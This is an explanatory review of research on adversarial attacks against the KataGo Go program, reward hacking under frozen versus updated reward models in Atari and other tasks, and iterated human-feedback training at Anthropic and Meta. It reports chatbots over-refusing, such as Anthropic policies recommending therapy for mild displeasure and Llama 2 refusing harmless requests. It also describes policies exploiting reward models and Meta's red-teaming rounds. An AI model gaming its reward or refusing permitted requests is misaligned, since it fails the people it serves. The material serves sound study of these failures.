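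All of the attacks captured rings, which differed in size, location and, most of all, the shape of the small group inside. Tseng and colleagues think a person who can beat one of these attacks could almost certainly beat them all, but KataGo's corrections did not carry over as easily between attacks.

The defence also weakened ordinary play somewhat. At 4,096 visits the ninth version lost 66% of its games to the June 2022 network it had started from, though it remained far stronger than any human.

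### A different network architecture

Wu's explanation depends partly on convolution, which moves information one step per layer, whereas a vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board within a single layer. Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer to play Go from scratch for 563 GPU-days, using a recipe close to KataGo's. They estimate that it matches top human professionals with 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals at a higher setting.

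The original cyclic attacker won 2.5% of games against the transformer program at 512 visits, though it had never trained against a transformer. After another 409 GPU-days of training against this program, an attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. The transformer even misjudged a ring on an 11 × 11 board, where the distances are short. A small convolutional program trained for comparison was also highly vulnerable to the new attacker, so the attack did not depend on a peculiarity of transformers.

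These results are evidence against convolution being the cause of the weakness, though a much deeper transformer might still behave differently. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because playing only against an identical opponent may discourage exploration. This fits the other half of Wu's explanation, that rings are too rare in self-play for the network to learn them.

### Does repeated patching converge?

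Repeated patching might work by making each new attack take more computing, until nobody has enough to mount one. Wang and colleagues found some support for this in 2023, when retraining their attacker took more computing per point of win rate than the first attack had. They thought it plausible that much more training on cyclic positions could make KataGo too hard for attackers to exploit.

The later official networks did not take more and more compute to beat. The May 2024 network had trained on cyclic positions for longest, yet its attacker needed the least further training and won more often than the attackers of the two previous networks. The comparison is loose, because later attackers built on earlier ones and the researchers stopped the runs at different points. They also attribute some of the December attacker's compute use to its long training schedule and to bad luck. Even so,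 the compute required is a weak barrier if someone can reuse an old attacker and beat the newest network after 293 GPU-days.

The nine-round experiment is more encouraging at high search depths, where both separately trained attackers stalled, but a stalled attack is weak evidence of a strong defence. The attackers from the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds also did badly against the KataGo versions they trained on, but the ninth attacker later beat those versions, even with deep search. The original cyclic attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it abruptly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

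Alternatively, patching might only move the weakness. A commenter under *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* imagined a network that cannot recognise rings in general. It learns to defend against rings in the top left corner, the attacker moves to the top right, and the network loses the first defence while learning the second. This cycle could repeat indefinitely.

Over nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues saw KataGo learn piecemeal but not forget, since it kept beating all the earlier attackers. The attacker trained against the May 2024 network also beat earlier networks, and Wu found that older networks misjudged the gift positions too. This suggests that the weaknesses had been there from the start and that each patch fixed one of them.

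Whether patching ever finishes depends on how many weaknesses there are and how well each correction generalises. Wu argues that there are combinatorially many kinds of ring. The ring may be big or small, with or without an eye, and the inner group may be alive, dead or undecided. Each group can have a different number of liberties, and there can be a ring inside the ring. A single attacker settles on one or two of these variants and has little reason to look for more.

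If ten such features had only two settings each, there would be 1,024 combinations. A round of attack and defence in the nine-round experiment took about 600 GPU-days on average, so all the computing that went into the May 2024 network would have covered about 70 rounds. Patching one variant per round would therefore use up that computing long before every variant was patched, unless each correction covered many of them. Corrections do seem to spread a little. The attacker trained against the December 2023 network formed almost the same inner shape in every game, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's retraining had left fewer shapes that worked.

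Tseng and colleagues argue that the defence could eventually succeed because learning to resist attacks takes much less compute than finding them. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 5,114 GPU-days and learning to resist them took 282. A more efficient way of finding varied attacks would let KataGo train on far more of them. Tseng and colleagues also suggest training against a population of opponents, or updating KataGo while an attacker is still learning. The attackers in these experiments could always practise against frozen copies of KataGo for as long as they needed. The attacker that followed KataGo's official releases did face a changing opponent, but KataGo was not yet training on that attacker's games.

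Besides considering how hard it is to train an attacker, Tseng and colleagues propose a test based on human skill. A program fails if a person of ordinary ability could take over at some point in a game and consistently do better. Every version of KataGo they tested fails, because an amateur would capture the inner group or decline to give away the two stones. Making attackers harder to train would not be enough to pass this test while such simple mistakes remained.

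### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

The most recent published attack results appear to be on the May 2024 network. KataGo also began releasing a larger and stronger network that month, but Tseng and colleagues did not attack it because adapting their software would have taken considerable work.

The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in an official match in July 2026. He had a two-stone handicap (extra stones at the start) and had studied KataGo for months. Many experts had thought even one win would be a success. He won the deciding game by playing calmly for territory and avoiding aggressive fights. This is unlike a cyclic attack, so the result is evidence about KataGo's ordinary strength but not much evidence about whether cyclic attacks still work.

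KataGo has also adopted transformers. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement by a company that sells Go analysis, credits the new network with "fewer misreads in complicated fights". Tseng and colleagues defeated a transformer, which is a reason to doubt that the architecture alone removes the weakness. But that program never trained on KataGo's collection of cyclic positions, so its losses do not settle how a transformer trained on them would fare.

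## Atari: frozen and continually updated reward models

Atari games keep a score that could train a policy, much as the result of a Go game trains KataGo. In two sets of experiments, researchers instead hid the score from the policy and trained it on a reward model fitted to comparisons of short clips. They used the score to check how well the policy played, so they could see when the predicted reward rose but the score did not.

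### Learning a game from short clips

Christiano and colleagues used their online system, in which playing, labelling and refitting run side by side, to train policies on seven Atari games. Each clip showed 25 steps of the game, or 1.7 seconds. The reward model assigned each step a reward based on the last four frames, and the sum over the clip was the clip's score in the Bradley-Terry formula. The researchers blacked out the on-screen game score because the network could have read the reward from it. They also withheld the signals that a life or a game had ended, because these would have hinted at the goal.

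In many of the experiments, a program replaced the human rater and chose whichever clip earned more points. These simulated labels are always right about the points, so when a policy trained on them plays badly, rating mistakes are not the cause.

The system collected 500 comparisons of an untrained policy's play before training began, then collected them more slowly as training went on. This schedule was a compromise between a good reward model at the start and fresh comparisons when the policy reached new situations. The reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that new ones had enough influence.

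### Endless rallies in Pong

To test whether the later labels mattered, Christiano and colleagues ran a version of the method that collected all its labels, about 5,500 simulated ones, at the start. Averaged over three runs, this version did poorly. In Pong, it sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but did not score any. The rallies became extremely long and repeated the same sequence of shots.

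Their explanation is distribution shift. A reward model fitted at the start captures only part of the true reward, and maximising that part can lead to bizarre behaviour.

This could happen in Pong, for example, where a player wins a point when the ball passes the opponent's paddle and loses one when it passes their own. An untrained policy misses most balls, so clips of its play probably contain many lost points and few won ones. Suppose the reward model learns to give −1 for a lost point and 0 for a won point.

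| Way of playing | Points won | Points lost | True score | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | 1 | 21 | −20 | −21 |
| strong | 21 | 5 | +16 | −5 |
| endless rally | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reward model predicts the highest reward for the endless rally, although the strong player scores much better. It ranks both above the untrained player, and everything it learned is correct, but it fails because of what the early clips did not show.

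Labels collected during training can fill this gap. A policy that has learned to return the ball will sometimes win a point by accident. If a rater compares that clip with one that shows only a rally, the reward model learns that winning points is good. But the comparison has to be made while such accidents still happen, because once the policy only rallies, no clip earns any points and the simulated rater must call every pair a tie.

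Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback generally has to be interleaved with reinforcement learning. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because the frozen reward model had been trained only on feedback about an untrained agent's play. A reward model frozen after training on good play might have done better.

### Freezing a finished reward model

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues tested this on nine games. They added recordings of an expert game tester to the 2017 method. The policy first learned to imitate the recordings, which helped in games where random play almost never earns a reward.

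Training then ran for 50 million steps, in 500 rounds of 100,000:

1. The policy trains against the reward model, which stays fixed for the round.
2. The system draws random pairs of clips from the play in that round.
3. A rater, usually the simulated one, compares the clips in each pair.
4. The reward model trains further on all the comparisons collected so far.

A full run used 6,800 labels, 500 of them before the main loop. A person would need about nine hours to provide them at 750 labels an hour, the rate Ibarz and colleagues assume. The labelled clips covered less than 1% of the policy's play. The label schedule implies roughly 50 comparisons in the first round and 5 in the last.

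The policy learned from both new play and a store of its past play. Each time the system reused a stored step, it recalculated the reward with the current reward model. Correcting the reward model therefore also removed the reward from earlier examples of the same exploit.

After these runs, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the best run of each game, froze it and trained a new policy on it from scratch. This setup seems to give freezing an advantage, because the new policy trained from its first step on a reward model fitted to all 6,800 labels, whereas the original policy had started with one fitted to a few hundred.

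In all nine games, the new policy failed to do significantly better than the policies trained online. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose sharply during training while the real score collapsed.

### Why a well-fitted reward model still had loopholes

Ibarz and colleagues chose those three games because they are hard to explore. Points are rare in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, so most pairs of clips are ties in which neither clip earns any, and the reward model learns little from them about what does earn points.

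The reward models in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye had nevertheless learned their labels well. A tie has a loss of at least log 2, or 0.69, because the best prediction for it is 50–50, so the share of ties sets a minimum loss for each game. The loss in these two games came fairly close to that minimum. In the racing game Enduro, the loss was more than four times the minimum, yet the policies beat the human expert. Enduro awards points continuously for speed, so many clips differ by a single point. The reward model missed those small differences but learned the important events, such as crashes. How well a reward model fit its labels was therefore a poor guide to whether a new policy could exploit it.

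Ibarz and colleagues also compared predicted reward with true reward in games played by fully trained policies. With simulated labels, the two agreed well in most games, especially when summed over 1,000 steps. Over 25 steps the agreement was coarser, and they suggest this made the reward model exploitable in games where a policy can take advantage of badly timed rewards.

Suppose that picking up a key earns points, and that clips showing a pickup always win their comparisons. The labels apply only to whole clips, so the reward model has to divide the credit among each clip's 25 steps. It might give 1 to the pickup and 0.1 to each step spent next to the key. If the original policy always took the key and moved on, clips with a pickup would still score highest and the reward model would predict the raters' choices correctly, so that policy's play would not reveal the error. But a policy that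 stood next to the key for 1,000 steps would collect a reward of 100 without picking anything up.

### What online updating did for the original policy

Online updating limits how long the policy can benefit from such a loophole, because the rater marks the exploit down once it appears in the clips. Late in training, a round yields only about 5 pairs, or 10 clips. If the policy spends half its time on the exploit, about 5 of those clips show it, and ten more rounds add about 50. If it spends 1% of its time on the exploit, only about one clip in ten rounds would show it, but the exploit would also do less damage.

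In some online runs, Ibarz and colleagues saw the true score drop temporarily as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes. They found that this exploitation of the reward function, usually called reward hacking, persisted only when the reward model was frozen.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda, cites both Atari experiments as preliminary evidence that reward models need online training. Because constant supervision could be too expensive, the agenda proposes that the policy help decide when it needs feedback, for instance when the reward model is uncertain.

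The Atari results offer little support for that proposal so far. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models together and asked raters about the clips on which the models disagreed most, but in some tasks this did worse than choosing clips at random. Ibarz and colleagues found no improvement over random choice, and the extra models slowed the updates. This method would also not send raters a loophole that all the models share, because it would cause no disagreement.

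The evidence for online updating has other limits. The curves that show predicted reward rising as the score fell come from one run per game, although the comparison of final scores covers all nine games. Most of the labels were simulated, and the simulated rater made no errors except those the researchers added. The game score both generated these labels and measured the final result, so correct labels pushed the policy towards a higher score.

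### When continued labelling did not help

Human raters' labels did not always match the game's rewards. Ibarz and colleagues ran the same online method with contractors, who received the clips in batches about every six hours, or every 12 rounds. The policies did about as well as with simulated labels in most games, better in Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

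In Pong and Breakout, the raters prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points. The resulting reward model sometimes made it worthwhile to drop the ball and collect an easy hit when play restarted. In Montezuma's Revenge, the raters penalised deaths, which do not lower the game's score, and the policy became passive. Raters also preferred clips in which the policy seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This trapped policies in repetitive behaviour instead of encouraging exploration.

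Labels kept arriving throughout these runs, as in the simulated ones, but they repeated the same preferences. Ibarz and colleagues treat these cases as a mismatch between the rater's goal and the game's, separate from reward hacking, though the result is much the same for a developer who wants a high score.

Random labelling errors mattered less. The contractors mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs. When the researchers added errors at that rate to simulated labels, scores barely changed in most games but fell substantially in Montezuma's Revenge.

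Human labels could also work better than the game's own score as a training signal. In Enduro, Christiano and colleagues found that a policy trained on human labels did better than one trained by the same algorithm on the real score. The policy trained on the score rarely passed a car by chance, so it seldom received any reward, while human raters rewarded any progress towards passing other cars.

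In Seaquest, the player commands a submarine that must surface for air, but the policies never learned to surface, even with simulated labels. Ibarz and colleagues had replaced the end of the game with a small penalty, which the policy could more than make up for by shooting enemies for longer instead of surfacing. The comparisons also carried too little information about the size of rewards. A simulated rater that always picks the clip with more points gives the same label for 10 points against 11 as for 10 against 100. More labels of the same kind would have repeated both problems. The policy scored about 500, against 12,400 for the same algorithm trained on the real score at every step.

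### Testing the reward model on a new policy

The frozen test showed that online updating kept the original policy on course but did not leave a reward model that was safe for training a new policy. During online training, the reward model only has to be right about behaviour close to the policy's current behaviour. Errors elsewhere do no harm unless the policy reaches them, and fresh labels can then correct them. A new policy may reach errors that the original never reached, when there are no new labels to correct them.

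*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) centres on relearning tests. In a relearning test, researchers freeze a finished reward model, train a new policy on it from random starting parameters, and measure the new policy against the true reward. Earlier work had mostly reported only how well the original policy performed.

Whether a failed relearning test matters depends on what the developer wants to keep. A developer who wants one policy for one environment can keep the policy and discard the reward model. McKinney and colleagues accept this but argue that such a method has then learned a policy, not a reward function. A developer might want to reuse the reward model later with a larger network or a better training algorithm, and the original policy's success would be little evidence that this is safe.

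### More training, worse reward model

One of their experiments used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot whose true reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for effort. They collected 2,000 simulated comparisons over 50 rounds and varied only how long the policy trained between rounds. Total policy training ranged from 1 million steps (about 20,000 per round) to 8 million (about 160,000 per round). At each setting, they trained ten reward models and then five new policies on each.

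Longer training between rounds made the original policy better and the new policies worse. Every case used the same number of labels, so the difference came from what the labels showed.

In an example run with 8 million steps, most of the clips came from behaviour with a high true reward. In one with 1 million steps, they were spread more evenly from bad to good. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the longer runs gave the reward model too few examples of the transition between poor and good movement. Once a robot runs well, its clips compare one good run with another, but a new policy starts by stumbling and needs a reward model that can rank those early attempts by how close they are to running.

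The reward models in the Atari study may have had a similar gap. Even their first 500 labels came from a policy that had already imitated an expert. The 2017 system collected labels on untrained play but kept only the latest 3,000 comparisons, so a run with 5,500 labels would have ended without any of those early ones. Ibarz and colleagues kept every comparison and still saw the failures, so keeping old labels is not enough alone to prevent them. McKinney and colleagues caution that the failures in HalfCheetah and in Atari may have different causes.

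The effect did not appear in every environment. In a 10 × 10 grid where the policy had to reach one corner, longer training between rounds did not make new policies noticeably worse, although the measured distance between the learned and true rewards grew after 400,000 steps. McKinney and colleagues suggest that in such a simple task, the original policy either finds the best behaviour under the learned reward in each round or fails to explore at all. That would leave little room for a gradual decline.

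### Two rooms and false rewards

Another experiment shows that the design of the reward model can change the result of a relearning test. In a 20 × 20 grid, divided into two rooms by a wall with a narrow gap, the policy earns reward for staying in the inside room. McKinney and colleagues compared a single reward network with the average of five, each trained on a different random sample of the comparisons.

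The original policies did about equally well in both cases. With the average of five, every new policy did at least as well as its original. With a single network, some new policies did much better than their originals, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing.

The original policies had spent most of their time inside, so few comparisons covered the outside room. The reward there depended on how each network happened to extrapolate, and some networks gave high rewards to cells they had hardly seen. A new policy could settle on one of those cells if its false reward was higher than any reward inside.

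Averaging networks helps because it shrinks the largest error. As a rough example, suppose the inside room gives a reward of 10 per step and each network's errors on 200 outside cells are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. The largest of the 200 errors is about 13.7 on average, so a single network will usually make some outside cell look better than staying inside. Averaging five independent networks divides the standard deviation by √5, which reduces the largest error to about 6.1. Real networks make similar errors on neighbouring cells and may share errors with each other, so the benefit would usually be smaller.

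Averaging reduced errors where labels were missing, without adding any labels. It cannot remove an error that all the networks share, such as one from the raters. The results also come from a small grid, and McKinney and colleagues warn that a design choice that helps at this scale may not solve the problem in larger tasks.

### Repairing a written reward function

In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) build a reward model by using comparisons to correct a hand-written reward function. They tested the method in four simulated tasks where training on the hand-written function leads to bad behaviour.

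| Task | Written reward | Behaviour it produces | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| setting lockdown rules in a pandemic | leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | strict lockdowns even when few people are infected | 6,241 |
| giving insulin to a diabetes patient | puts the cost of treatment first | low costs at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 |
| driving cars that merge onto a highway | average speed of all vehicles | cars block the on-ramp so that highway traffic stays fast | 361 |
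| watering tomatoes on a grid | counts tomatoes that look watered | visits to a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered | 361 |

The method adds a learned correction g to the written reward. In each round, it trains a policy on the corrected reward and compares that policy's behaviour with a reference policy's. The reference policy can be crude, such as one that imitates a few expert demonstrations. The method then refits g to all the comparisons so far.

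A comparison can usually be satisfied in more than one way. Suppose the written reward gives 10 to a run in which cars block the ramp and 6 to ordinary driving, and the rater prefers ordinary driving. The correction could raise ordinary driving above 10 or lower blocking below 6. Raising the reward for ordinary driving would make the reference policy's mediocre habits look excellent. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore add two penalties to the usual loss on comparisons:

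$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + \frac{\lambda_1}{|D^+|} \sum_{D^+} \left[ g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2 \right] + \frac{\lambda_2}{|D^-|} \sum_{D^-} g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2$$

Here τ is one complete run of behaviour and g(τ) is the total correction along it. D⁺ contains the pairs that the written reward already ranked as the rater did, and D⁻ contains those it ranked wrongly. The penalty on D⁺ discourages any change where the written reward was right. The penalty on D⁻ discourages changes to the preferred run, so the correction mostly lowers the reward of the worse one. Both weights shrink as D⁺ grows, so the rater's comparisons can eventually override the penalties.

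Over three training runs per task, and within the number of comparisons tested, the method matched or beat every alternative, including a version of the 2017 approach that learned its reward model from scratch. The performance of several alternatives rose and fell as they received more comparisons, because a small change in the reward could greatly change the policy's behaviour. A developer without access to the true reward would not know at which round to stop.

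The labels were simulated from the true reward and covered complete runs in three of the tasks and long segments in the insulin task. Thousands of steps of insulin doses would be much harder for a person to judge than a two-second clip of Pong, so the number of comparisons is a poor measure of the human effort the method would need.

### New policies on a repaired reward

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then tested their repaired rewards by training new policies on them from different random seeds. In the traffic, insulin and pandemic tasks, these policies still came close to the best achievable performance.

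The repair method's training procedure may explain why these rewards held up when some of the Atari ones did not. In the Atari system, one policy continued through all the rounds, so the reward model never had to guide a policy that was starting again. The repair method trains a new policy in every round, starting from the reference policy's parameters in three of the tasks and from random ones in the tomato task. Each round therefore shows whether the current reward can guide a policy from the start, and the comparisons reveal any exploit the policy finds during training. The researchers did not test this explanation separately, and the written reward and the added penalties may also have contributed.

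The new policies also trained for longer than the policies used during the repair. Performance held up in the traffic task and improved in the pandemic task, but in the insulin task it eventually got worse when training ran for substantially more steps than during the repair.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a guarantee that helps explain this limit. It assumes that the labels contain no mistakes and cover every possible pair of runs from the trained policy and the reference, and that the repaired reward fits them exactly. If the best policy under the repaired reward then stops changing from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference. This holds because the repaired reward ranks its best policy at or above the reference, and the rater has already compared the two. If the reference were better, correcting the reward with those labels would have changed the ranking.

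The proof assumes that each round finds the best possible policy for the current reward. Real training stops earlier, so the policy that the rater sees may still be some way from the best one. Longer training moves the policy further, towards behaviour that no comparison has covered. The insulin result is consistent with this, although the experiment does not show which part of the reward failed.

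Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise training a new policy on a repaired reward for the same number of steps as the repair used. They had shortened training in all four tasks to save computing, after checking that the written reward still led to bad behaviour and the true reward to good behaviour. The limit on safe reuse of the insulin reward therefore depends partly on how much computing they used in each round. To train a policy for longer, a developer would also need to collect comparisons from the longer runs.

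## Iterated human feedback for chatbots at Anthropic and Meta

When OpenAI researchers applied learning from human comparisons to language models, they first collected labels throughout training, as the 2017 Atari system had, and then switched to collecting them in batches. Anthropic and Meta later trained chatbots using the batch method.

### From continuous labels to batches

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on four tasks. Two involved continuing a passage of fiction, in either a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, and two involved summarising either news articles or Reddit posts. Raters picked the best of four outputs.

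In the online runs, raters kept labelling while the policy trained. Before the policy's nth training sample, out of N in total, the system needed

$$l(n) = l_0 + (L - l_0)\left(1 - (1 - n/N)^2\right)$$

labels, where l₀ is the number collected before training and L is the final total. Halfway through training, three-quarters of the later labels had to be in, and the policy paused if the raters fell behind. The system refitted the reward model 19 times during training, each time on all the labels so far. The researchers also trained policies on frozen reward models whose labels covered only the original model's output.

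On the style tasks, the two methods tied at 5,000 labels. On summaries, with 60,000 labels each, raters preferred the online policy on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles (71% for Reddit in the paper's introduction). Ziegler and colleagues caution that training runs vary considerably and are expensive to repeat with human raters. In the same evaluation, the Reddit policy trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time, so differences of this size could be mostly noise.

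The online summariser also learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which the researchers had not wanted. It did this 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Raters preferred its Reddit summaries to human-written ones in 96% of cases, probably because they could quickly check copied sentences for accuracy. New labels collected throughout the run kept rewarding the copying. Ziegler and colleagues say that continuous labelling made quality control harder, so they failed to notice and penalise the copying.

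They gave three reasons for abandoning continuous labelling:

- Labelling, reward-model training and policy training ran as one system, so a fault in any part stopped all of it.
- The researchers could not easily change and test one part at a time.
- By the time they identified a careless rater, the reward model might already have trained on that person's labels.

They proposed iterated retraining on batches of labels instead. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues adopted this approach for summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They sent raters large batches of pairs, drawn from the current policy, the initial policy, human-written summaries and other sources, and retrained on all the labels collected so far. They also gave raters detailed instructions and regular feedback. Raters then agreed with the researchers on 77% of pairs, slightly more often than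 the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

The resulting summaries were much better. Raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. But Stiennon and colleagues had changed the labelling schedule, the management of raters and the size of the models at the same time, and did not test batches against continuous labelling. Their results show that batches can work well, but they don't establish whether batches caused the improvement.

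### Anthropic's test of a frozen reward model

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a chatbot with 52 billion parameters at Anthropic. Raters chatted with it and chose between two responses at each turn. A reward model fitted to their choices about helpfulness was well calibrated overall on new choices, meaning that the gap between two responses' scores accurately predicted how often raters preferred the higher-scoring one.

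Its accuracy fell, however, when both responses scored highly, and kept falling as the scores rose. Good responses are harder to tell apart, and the data contained few of them. Their scores are also closer together, which lowers the accuracy of even a perfect predictor. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of winning when the scores differ by 1, but only 52% when they differ by 0.1. The drop in accuracy was therefore weak evidence on its own that the reward model was wrong about good responses.

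In a second, more direct test, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and fitted a separate reward model to each half. They trained a policy on the first model's scores and used the second model only to evaluate the policy. The two models gave similar scores until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the first model's scores kept rising, and the second model's did not rise to match. Larger reward models were more robust.

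This check detects overoptimisation without new human labels, but it can miss errors that both reward models share, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. Both halves of the data came from the same raters judging answers from the same models. The scores are therefore likely to separate only after true quality has stopped improving.

### The weekly loop

Bai and colleagues blamed the unreliable high scores on a lack of comparisons between good responses, because the original model seldom wrote good ones. They addressed this by retraining roughly once a week for about five weeks. In each round they put the best current policy into the chat interface that raters used, then trained new reward models on both the old and new comparisons. They called this "iterated online" training, although the reward model stayed fixed while each policy trained.

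Every new policy started from the same initial model, so it did not inherit its predecessor's exploits. Anthropic made this model by context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if it had just read a long prompt showing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Other laboratories usually start from a model trained to imitate example answers. The KL penalty hardly restrained the policy because its weight was only 0.001. A KL divergence of 100 nats lowered the reward by 0.1 points, too little to offset most gains from an exploit.

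Reinforcement learning also makes a policy's answers more alike, which leaves raters with less variety to compare. Bai and colleagues therefore deployed several policies at once, taken from different training stages and rounds. This also let them compare the versions using the choices raters were already making.

The loop added 22,000 comparisons to the about 140,000 the team had already collected. Some of those earlier comparisons came from rejection sampling, in which the initial model writes several responses (usually 16) and the rater sees the one that a reward model scores highest.

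### How much the loop helped

Raters clearly preferred the policies from the loop to policies trained only on the earlier data. The later policies, however, had about 20% more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison of two policies, trained for helpfulness only and with identical settings:

| | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| comparisons from the initial model | about 44,000 | about 15,000 |
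| comparisons from rejection sampling | none | about 15,000 |
| comparisons from the weekly policies | none | about 15,000 |

Bai and colleagues plot the Elo ratings of both policies over training and describe the second as "clearly preferred". The datasets were the same size, so having more labels cannot explain the gain.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of the weekly loop, though. A third of the second policy's data came from rejection sampling, which needs a reward model but no retrained policy, and this data may have produced some or most of the gain. Bai and colleagues also think rater quality probably improved during the project, which would favour the later data. Separating these causes would require runs that change one thing at a time, which other researchers have done with simulated raters.

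Retraining did not make the reward model's scores accurate either. Bai and colleagues converted the final reward model's scores into predicted Elo ratings, at about 174 Elo points per point of score, and the predictions were much higher than the ratings from human choices. A large part of the error came from a difference in prompts. During training, the policy wrote one response at the end of an existing conversation, but in the human test it also wrote earlier turns, and the reward model gave those conversations lower scores. The rest may come from errors in the reward model or in the conversion to a single scale.

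### Refusals that more labels would not have fixed

Earlier in the project, many of Anthropic's policies gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed mild displeasure.

Bai and colleagues traced this to the question they had asked raters. Raters tried to provoke harmful responses, to explore how the chatbot could go wrong, and then chose the *more harmful* of two. The reward model learned what to avoid but saw few examples of a good reply to a harmful request, such as an explanation of why the request is dangerous. The policy could therefore easily get a very high harmlessness score by refusing. Its harmlessness scores rose to the upper end of the range in the labelled data, where the reward model had little training data, while its helpfulness scores stayed well within the range of the helpfulness data.

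Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would probably not have helped, because raters who consider a flat refusal the least harmful response would keep ranking it that way. Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and planned to ask raters for the best response instead. The weekly loop collected no harmlessness comparisons, so it did not test whether retraining could correct the refusals.

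### Llama 2

Meta used a similar loop with far more labels. Touvron and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, collected about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches and trained five successive versions of the chatbot, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Raters wrote a prompt and chose between answers from two model variants. The researchers fitted separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. They used the safety score when a prompt looked risky or an answer's safety score fell below a threshold, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

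To limit distribution shift, Meta's Llama 2 team gathered new human comparisons using the latest versions of the chat model before each round of tuning. They also kept older public datasets in the training data, hoping this would help the reward models generalise and prevent reward hacking.

Until the fourth version, the policy learned only by rejection sampling. The most recent model generated several answers to each prompt, the best available reward model picked the highest-scoring one, and the next version was trained to imitate it. Rejection sampling limits how far the policy can exploit the reward model in a single round. For example, choosing the best of 64 answers moves the distribution by at most log 64, about 4.2 nats. For later versions, Meta added a stage of ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

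The third version, trained only on answers sampled from the second, was worse than its predecessors at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. For later versions, the researchers added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data. They report that this fixed the problem but give no figures, and they compare the method to AlphaStar's training against past players.

To detect overoptimisation, Touvron and colleagues scored their policies with a second reward model trained on varied public datasets. Its scores did not diverge from those of the main reward models, and Touvron and colleagues suggest that the repeated updates may have helped prevent divergence. As in Anthropic's half-data experiment, the second reward model could share errors with the main ones, especially since those had also been trained on public data.

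### Why the later versions were better

Llama 2's apparent lead over ChatGPT shrank as the judge became more independent of Llama 2's training. Meta's reward models rated Llama 2 above ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety from the third version onwards. GPT-4, used as a more neutral judge, gave Llama 2 a smaller lead, though the latest version still won more than 60% of comparisons. Human raters, using a different set of about 4,000 prompts, preferred the largest Llama 2 model 36% of the time and ChatGPT 32.5%, and rated the rest as ties.

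Meta's comparisons of successive versions do not show how much came from fresh labels. Between the first version and the fifth, the researchers:

- collected many more labels and prompts
- asked raters for progressively harder prompts
- changed the training algorithm
- added answers from earlier versions to the training data
- introduced a method for making the chatbot remember instructions

Touvron and colleagues argue that, other things being equal, a more accurate reward model directly improves the policy. The reward models became more accurate with more data, but in Baldo and colleagues' counselling experiment, held-out accuracy was a poor guide to exploits.

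Meta also had more than 350 people take part in exercises to provoke unsafe responses, and trained its models on the results. For the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, the number of successful prompts per person per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. On average, each new candidate model resisted 90% of the prompts that had worked in earlier exercises. As with KataGo, patching known attacks worked fairly well, but testers could still find new ones.

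Llama 2's chat models still refused harmless requests. According to Lambert, their release became a focus of complaints about "too much RLHF", and people often tested the models by asking how to "kill" a computer process. He argues that the training method alone was not to blame, because Meta's data guidelines also set the balance between safety and usefulness.

### What a round costs

| Project | Comparisons | How labels arrived |
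|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | up to 60,000 per summariser | continuously |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | about 65,000 | large batches |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | about 162,000 | 22,000 of them in a loop updated about weekly |
| Touvron and colleagues, 2023 | about 1.4 million | 14 weekly batches |

Anthropic's loop needed about 4,400 comparisons a week. If its roughly 30 regular raters did all the work, each supplied about 150 comparisons a week, or 37 conversations. Meta averaged about 100,000 comparisons a week. If writing a prompt and comparing two answers took five minutes, this would take about 210 people working 40 hours a week.

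Policy training was quicker than collecting labels. Reinforcement learning on the largest Llama 2 model took 200 to 400 steps of about 330 seconds each, or roughly 18 to 37 hours per run. For a smaller, 32-billion-parameter model, *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports that a run took about 72 hours on 64 graphics chips, or 4,600 chip-hours. A developer who repeats the loop weekly therefore spends more time waiting for labels than training the policy.

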